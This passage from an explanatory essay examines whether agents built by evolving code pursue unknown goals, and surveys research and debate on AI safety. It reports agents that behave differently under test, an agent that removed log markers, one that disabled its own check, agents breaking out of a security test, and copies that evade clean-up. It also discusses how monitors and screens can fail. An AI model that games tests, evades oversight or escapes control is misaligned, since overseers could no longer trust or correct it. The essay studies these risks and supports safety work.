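| Lamp above the charger | Reaches both | Reaches both | Reaches both |
| Lamp and charger at opposite ends | Goes to the charger | Goes to the lamp | Goes to the lamp |
| Lamp and charger behind a wall with a way round | Goes round | Goes round | Stops at the wall |

If a robot goes to the lamp in the second room and around the wall in the third, its goal is probably to reach the lamp, although a robot with an extra reflex for following walls would do the same. More tests can rule out more explanations, but only those that somebody has thought of.

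Some differences can't appear at all in the training environment. In the box experiment, nothing could end the agent's life early, so adding 1 to every reward would make every option better by the same amount and wouldn't change which behaviour was best. That amount would be 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, because the agents multiplied each later step's reward by a further 0.99.

Suppose the world now has a door that ends the agent's life, with no reward afterwards, and no food ever appears. At about −0.05 per step, staying is worth roughly −5, so an agent that maximises reward should leave. If every reward is 1 higher, staying is worth about 95, so the agent should stay. Two agents that had already learned the best behaviour in the world without a door, one under each set of rewards, could act identically until they reached a door and then make opposite choices.

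### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. For any large number of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number, so it takes about three million such trials to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

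An agent within this bound could still have a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost 1,000 failures in a million uses. The bound holds only if the trials played no part in selecting the agent.

The trials must be independent too. If the 3,000 trials consist of 100 attempts in each of 30 mazes, and the agent always succeeds or always fails in a given maze, there are only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then nearly 10% of mazes.

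The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials won't include it. If the testing procedure never produces that situation, running more trials won't show how the agent behaves in it.

### The organisms that stopped copying during tests

A case from Avida shows how a test can select for agents that behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, described it in the Lehman collection of anecdotes. He wanted to study a population that could not evolve to copy itself faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

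Copying speeds stayed level at first but later rose, which should have been impossible. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers, whereas the inputs in the main environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and still copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Random mutations sometimes made copying depend on the inputs. Among the faster mutants, the system deleted those that also copied quickly on the test inputs and kept those that did not. The survivors' offspring inherited this dependence, though no organism needed to know about the test or intend to deceive anyone.

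Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising because some organisms now only occasionally performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in a single test, and could still copy itself faster later. Ten independent tests would have reduced its chance of looking slow every time to about 1 in 1,000. Ofria finally measured copying speed in the main environment and removed any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors, so there was no longer a separate test to recognise.

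Repeating the original test 3,000 times would not have improved it, because every repetition would have used the same inputs. Ofria noticed the problem only because he was also measuring the main population.

### Looking for goals inside an agent

Inspection can reveal behaviour that the tests don't trigger. Someone reading the Avida organisms' code, for example, might have noticed that copying depended on the inputs, even without knowing about the fault in the test. The best evidence of a goal comes from changing the part of the agent that seems to represent it. If the robot stores the position of the lamp, the designer can change the stored position and see whether the robot goes to the new one.

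In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" fully describes what it had learned. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing the values there they could often steer the network towards a place they chose.

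In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, had learned to plan without being programmed to. They could predict from its internal values which way it would later push each box, and changing those values altered what it did. The network had memory and had trained on a great variety of puzzles, which fits the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues proposed. One network is modest support for the theory, but it shows that a search for good behaviour can produce internal planning.

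In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover an unknown goal. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score such models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This was easier than looking for a goal that might not exist, because the teams knew there was something to find and some of the training data described the flaws.

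All three studies examined trained networks, but similar methods should work on evolved ones. With each method, researchers also need to check whether the agent uses the information they find. An agent can keep a description of an outcome after that description has stopped guiding its behaviour, as Ackley and Littman's later agents did with their food ratings.

The search can save all of an evolved agent's ancestors, which helps an investigator trace where its behavior came from. If the agent behaves oddly in a new situation, the designer can run each ancestor in the same situation, find the first one that behaves oddly, and compare its code with its parent's. If Ofria had done this with the Avida organisms, he could have found the mutation that first made copying depend on the inputs.

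## Deciding whether to build agents by evolving code

Some writers think it is unsafe to evolve a highly capable agent, because its designers would not know what it was trying to achieve. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evolving code can produce capable agents that nobody understands.
2. Selection depends on what agents do in tests, not on the goals behind their behaviour.
3. The designers therefore don't know what goals the agents have.
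4. Goals that nobody chose will probably not be the ones the designers intended.

If all four are true, greater ability makes the problem worse, since a more capable agent is better at achieving the wrong thing.

Steps 3 and 4 need more support than this. Designers who can't infer an agent's goals from its test results might still discover them by inspecting it or testing it in new situations. The risk in step 4 depends on how many goals fit the tests. If ten goals would lead to a perfect score, and the search was equally likely to produce any of them, the intended goal would have a 10% chance of evolving. Tests that ruled out eight of the others would raise that to 50%. Nobody can do this calculation for a real search, because they would need a list of the possible goals and how often each would evolve.

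### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on evolved goals

Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He imagined making many copies of an AI, mutating them blindly and keeping those that played chess best. Any feature that didn't help win games would waste computing time. If the original AI took people's interests into account, a mutation that stopped it from doing so would look like a gain in efficiency. He thought that with enough computing power, this process might produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It would probably not be "Friendly", his word for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, but he didn't claim to know what it would be instead.

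Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that evolution always produces an instinct to survive and reproduce. In this tournament, only lost games threaten the AI's existence, so it would evolve a tendency to protect its pawns but not its own memory. The argument from unknown goals therefore doesn't require evolved agents to be selfish.

He returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that evolved code does what the designer asked most of the time under the tested conditions, but may also do something else. He was thinking of an AI that rewrites itself many times and has to preserve its original aim exactly in each rewrite.

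Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers evolution as a way to give an AI good values. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to the book, the idea is attractive because humans evolved to have values that humans like, and perhaps people could select for such values in digital agents. Bostrom objected that a powerful search may find a design that meets the formal criteria but not people's unstated expectations. In the same year, he and Yudkowsky used the example of the bank's mortgage software to make the claim about opacity.

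These texts rely on reasoning and thought experiments. Later experiments support step 2 best, since the maze network would have done well in training whether it learned to head for the cheese or the corner. Step 1 has less support because some evolved programs are easy to read, and nobody has evolved a generally capable agent from scratch.

### How much computation it might take

Jeff Clune argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) that a search might be the fastest way to general AI. Most researchers, he wrote, try to discover the components of intelligence one by one and hope to combine them later. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search simultaneously for the structure of the neural network, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the agent learns. AutoML-Zero is a small attempt to search for learning algorithms, and POET is a small attempt to search for environments.

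He gave two main reasons. First, in machine learning, learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones once enough data and computing power were available. Second, Darwinian evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence on Earth.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely it was. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely it was lives on one of those planets. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve intelligence.

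Convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately, avoids part of this problem. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and humans would be here even if those animals didn't. So the animals' abilities are some evidence that evolution can produce moderate intelligence without extraordinary luck, but weaker evidence about the last steps to human intelligence.

Even if luck wasn't necessary, the cost could be enormous. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total. This corresponds to roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, mostly in very small animals such as worms, over several hundred million years. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest figure it had published at that time. The ratio is

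10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴,

or 200 trillion. More recent models may have used more computation, but even a training run 1,000 times as large would fall short by a factor of 200 billion.

If computing power doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 95 years. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports a similar estimate by Shulman and Bostrom of more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The computing power used in training runs has recently grown much faster because companies have also spent more. If it grew fivefold every year, the gap would close in about 20 years, but no company could keep increasing its spending fast enough for that long.

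Cotra's estimate could be far too high for a deliberate search, because natural evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence and most of the computation took place in animals that were not ancestors of any intelligent species. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. And if intelligence was unlikely to evolve on Earth, repeating Earth's history once might not be enough. If the chance was one in a million, it would take about 10⁴⁷ operations on average to repeat that history faithfully until intelligence evolved.

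### Why people may design the learning algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes challenged step 1 in a different way. He distinguished an outer search that discovers a learning algorithm, as evolution did for the brain, from the learning that happens within one lifetime. He expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have for nearly all successful machine-learning systems, and to use automated searches mainly for settings and details.

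The time needed for testing supports him. The outer search can't fully score a learning algorithm until an agent has used it to learn. If learning takes a month, 1,000 generations take about 83 years, even when all the agents in a generation learn at the same time. Short trials would help only if early progress predicts later ability.

If Byrnes is right, the worry about evolving an intelligent agent from scratch becomes much less pressing. But steps 2 to 4 could still apply to an agent whose learning algorithm people wrote, because its designers would understand how it learns but not necessarily what goals it has learned to pursue.

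Yudkowsky made a related point about computing power in 2001. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of it to use on improving itself, and testing each change takes 10. It could devote 990 units to thinking of one change, 90 to each of ten changes, or 10 to each of fifty. It could also use all 1,000 to test a hundred blind mutations. He expected more thought per change to be better in nearly all cases, and found it hard to imagine a mature AI using directed evolution for anything larger than a sorting routine.

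He was partly right. AlphaEvolve still selects among many candidate programs, which can be much longer than a sorting routine, but it doesn't rely on blind mutation.

Agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, avoid most of the computation that Cotra estimated, because they start with a language model that can already write programs. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is therefore no reason to think these agents will stay weak.

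Step 1 applies to them differently, because the language model is hard to understand rather than the evolved code. Selection can still favour code that gets a high score by the wrong means, as it did with the agent that removed the markers from its own log.

### Whether selection makes agents selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a more specific prediction than step 4. He argued that competition would make AI systems selfish, with a tendency to preserve themselves and gain power. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection:

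- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Differential fitness:** some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents.

Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because there are many different systems and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He expected companies and governments under pressure to beat their rivals to adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more control. He also expected those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

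Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting, but Hendrycks's conclusion depends on who does it. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Current AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since a model such as GPT-4 did not produce its own successor.

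They add that AI development also differs from typical natural selection because developers copy ideas from one another, make large changes at once, and can partly predict their effects. Competition also doesn't always reward danger. Aviation has become safer because passengers and regulators demand safety, and an airline with a poor safety record can lose customers.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. They agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous to let AI systems compete for resources and reproduce without human control.

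Their reply convincingly answers the claim that any selection produces selfishness, but it doesn't refute step 4. A breeder can select for obedient behaviour, but different goals may lead to the same obedient behaviour in the tests. The designer of the robot that learned to approach green lamps controlled all of its reproduction, and the robot still ended up with the wrong goal.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss agents that deliberately hide their goals in order to pass selection. They object that this scenario presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers reacting. But the Avida organisms that copied slowly only during tests show that a deceptive pattern can evolve without a prior selfish intention. However, those organisms were also competing to copy themselves quickly between tests, and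 a breeder of software agents doesn't have to allow that competition.

Instrumental convergence is a separate argument for expecting similar behaviour without natural selection. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep running and gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper, so their reply to Hendrycks doesn't answer it.

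### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, revived the debate. Its authors are the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder setting, people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment, so the systems that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them. Ray's Tierra is a small, contained example of an ecosystem setting.

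Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is necessarily safe either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their main reason is that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, but developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which may make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

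Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for agents that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them can evade a clean-up program that removes 99.9% of the others. After one clean-up, about 1,000 ordinary copies and the 100 evasive ones remain, which raises the evasive share from 0.01% to 9%. After a second clean-up, it is 99%. They therefore want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

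An evolving system doesn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants do. Boudry agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the debate concentrates too much on human-level intelligence.

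Evolving AI could also change much faster than a virus. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such AI to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from other species. A language model could identify an ability it lacks, find code that provides it, and add that code without waiting for a lucky mutation.

Boudry responded in PNAS with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disputes how close current systems are to an ecosystem setting. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward one. Boudry points out that its agents reproduce according to their scores on benchmarks that people chose, so it is a breeder setting. He seems to be right about this, because the agents could not create descendants outside the search.

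They also disagree about whether selection by many different people resembles farming. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology. A company may select for obedience, while a social media platform selects for attention and criminals select for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders with their own aims also produced the many kinds of dogs and crops. Criminals who breed harmful agents are still choosing which ones to copy.

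Both descriptions are accurate, but safety depends on whether somebody can stop the copying. Thousands of dog breeders could each stop breeding their own dogs, whereas nobody can recall every copy of a public model. Most of those copies still need a person to run them, though.

Boudry's example for cognitive ability is chess programs, which developers have selected for skill over decades without making them harder to control. The example is weak reassurance about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands on a computer.

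Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that testing of AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that it examines what a system does and not how it works. Breeding can therefore go wrong, because even thousands of successful trials can't rule out rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but point out that such abilities could make an ecosystem setting possible.

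In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point about testing but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. They knew nothing about genes and judged dogs by how they looked and behaved. The comparison only partly supports his reply, because a breeder who misses a dangerous trait in one dog has a problem in one place, whereas a developer can release the same flawed agent to millions of users at once.

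Boudry's more basic objection is that current AI systems don't have goals in the sense that evolved creatures do. They have only narrow targets that people have given them, without an animal's lasting drives and tendency to preserve itself. He also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. The objection challenges steps 3 and 4, which assume that there are goals to discover.

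But in program evolution, an agent can gain more future copies by misleading the evaluator, because a falsely high score raises its chance of becoming a parent. An agent with a narrow target can also cause serious harm without any drive to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Those agents did not come from this kind of selection, but the break-in shows that an isolated test and a limited task aren't always enough to contain a capable system.

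The two sides also disagree about how much caution is reasonable. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that such caution can cause harm. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution because people burned fossil fuels instead.

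These are good reasons to weigh what each measure would sacrifice against the harm it might prevent, instead of accepting or rejecting precaution in general. Banning all program evolution would sacrifice many useful and fairly harmless programs. Banning the release of agents that copy themselves would sacrifice little by comparison, and Boudry supports doing so.

He expects that some AI systems will eventually escape control anyway, by accident or because somebody releases them. He compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without eliminating them, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These comparisons make human extinction seem less likely, but they apply less well to agents that can find new security flaws by themselves.

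### Measuring whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful but hard to enforce until regulators can measure it. They propose checking a system for five properties:

- **Replication:** it can create new instances without a person.
- **Inheritance:** prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
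- **Variation:** it can rewrite, retrain or combine parts of itself.
- **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, market success or evasion determine which versions continue.
- **Access:** it can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or other ways to affect the world.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of each version, including its prompts, memories, tools and reward models. They would also set conditions for release, such as no independent purchases of cloud computing, no unsupervised deployment, and the ability to revoke any version. Developers would have to test in advance whether the system still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar situations.

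The list identifies what to look for, but most of its thresholds are yes-or-no conditions, and it doesn't say how to measure them. Counting the properties also wouldn't distinguish the two settings. A search over coding agents in a sealed environment has inheritance, variation and selection, and its agents can use a command line. It is still a breeder setting as long as the search program makes all the copies and the agents can't change that program or reach other computers. Regulators would therefore learn more from testing whether agents can copy themselves outside the search than from counting the five properties.

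### Five questions before a run

The same words, "evolving code", cover projects with very different risks. This table compares three of them.

| Question | A bin-packing rule | A coding agent in a sealed environment | An agent that can rent its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls copying? | The search program | The search program, if the seal holds | Possibly the agent |
| What can change? | One function | Tools, prompts and possibly logs | Anything it can edit on its servers |
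| What does the evaluator see? | Every packing | Test results and records | Only part of what the agent does |
| What can people read? | The whole rule | The code, but not the language model's reasoning with certainty | Perhaps only the versions they can find |
| What can people undo? | Everything | Nearly everything | Not copies they can't find, or effects on other people |

**Copying.** The designer should know which process creates new candidates and be able to stop it. That process may change after release, when other people can copy the agent. An agent that holds passwords, money or a cloud account may be able to copy itself outside the search. Withholding these is usually easier than finding the copies later.

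Yudkowsky preferred not to use directed evolution at all, but he described how someone might make it less dangerous. The search would evolve separate components instead of whole agents and would not mutate the part that represents goals. Each component would have its own tests, so a mutation that interfered with other parts should show up as a test failure. The designer would start with an agent whose goals people already understood, and make survival and reproduction depend entirely on performing tasks.

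This directly answers step 4, because the designer chooses the goals before the search begins. But it requires an agent that represents its goals separately and reliably. Ackley and Littman could build such agents, but a language model has no single file of goals that a designer can lock.

Yudkowsky also proposed two layers of screening for harmful mutations. The first would use a tenth of the available capacity and should be enough by itself, while the second would use all of it. If the second screen caught something the first missed, the designer would treat it as a catastrophe and abandon this kind of tournament.

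Harmful mutations that pass the first screen but are caught by the second warn developers that one could get past both. If the second screen misses one in 1,000 of the harmful mutations that reach it, it should catch about 1,000 for each one it misses. But if both screens have the same blind spot, the first harmful mutation to pass one will also pass the other, without any warning. The two screens should therefore use different methods, such as behavioural tests in unfamiliar situations and inspection of the agent's code.

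Designers should decide in advance what result would make them stop the project. If nobody can explain why an agent succeeds, they could limit it to suggesting actions for a person to approve. This helps only if the person can judge the suggestions and has time to do so.

Yudkowsky suggested a "flight recorder" that would record every outside input to an AI, with its exact timing, on storage that nobody can alter. If the hardware always behaves the same way given the same inputs, investigators can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An agent that hid its intentions would then have to hide them from every inspection method that people might develop later.

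He expected this to take a lot of computation, since replaying a period takes as much as the original run. A small evolutionary search can keep a record with less computation by saving each candidate's code, the random numbers, the language model's replies and the test results. Such records help people explain a failure and go back to an earlier version, but they can't reverse a payment or recover a stolen password. People should therefore limit an agent's ability to cause permanent effects until they have tested the agent more thoroughly.

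### Controlling a search that should surprise people

Open-ended search makes these questions harder to settle in advance, because its purpose is to produce things nobody expected. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman describe this as a tension between control and creativity. They mainly offer research questions rather than finished methods, including whether people can control such a search predictably without losing what makes it useful.

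In experiments with Avida, some of the mutations that led to the hardest function first made programs worse. A designer who rejects every candidate that looks unpromising or strange may therefore prevent the search from reaching its best results. A check that works for early candidates may also fail for later ones with different abilities.

Limiting what candidate programs can affect hinders invention less than limiting which kinds of programs are allowed. A strange program can survive in a sealed environment without access to anyone's files. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in isolated environments with time limits, and recorded the agents' ancestry in an archive. These precautions limited what the agents could damage, but did not prevent one from disabling a check inside its own environment.

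Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that safety work must continue throughout an open-ended system's development because the system keeps changing. A single approval before the search starts covers only the kinds of candidate people expect. The designer could instead require a new review whenever agents gain a tool, solve a new kind of task or change how they produce offspring.

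The designer could also regularly check how well reviewers predict new agents' behavior in unfamiliar tests, an idea suggested by the learnability condition that Hughes and colleagues proposed. If the predictions stop improving while the agents become more capable, that is a good reason to pause the search.

Many projects don't need to evolve an agent. A company that wants better delivery routes can evolve a routing program, test it, read its code and let staff decide when to use it. An evolved agent that also negotiates with customers, spends money and changes its own code might save more work, but the company would have to find out what goals it pursues before trusting it with those tasks.
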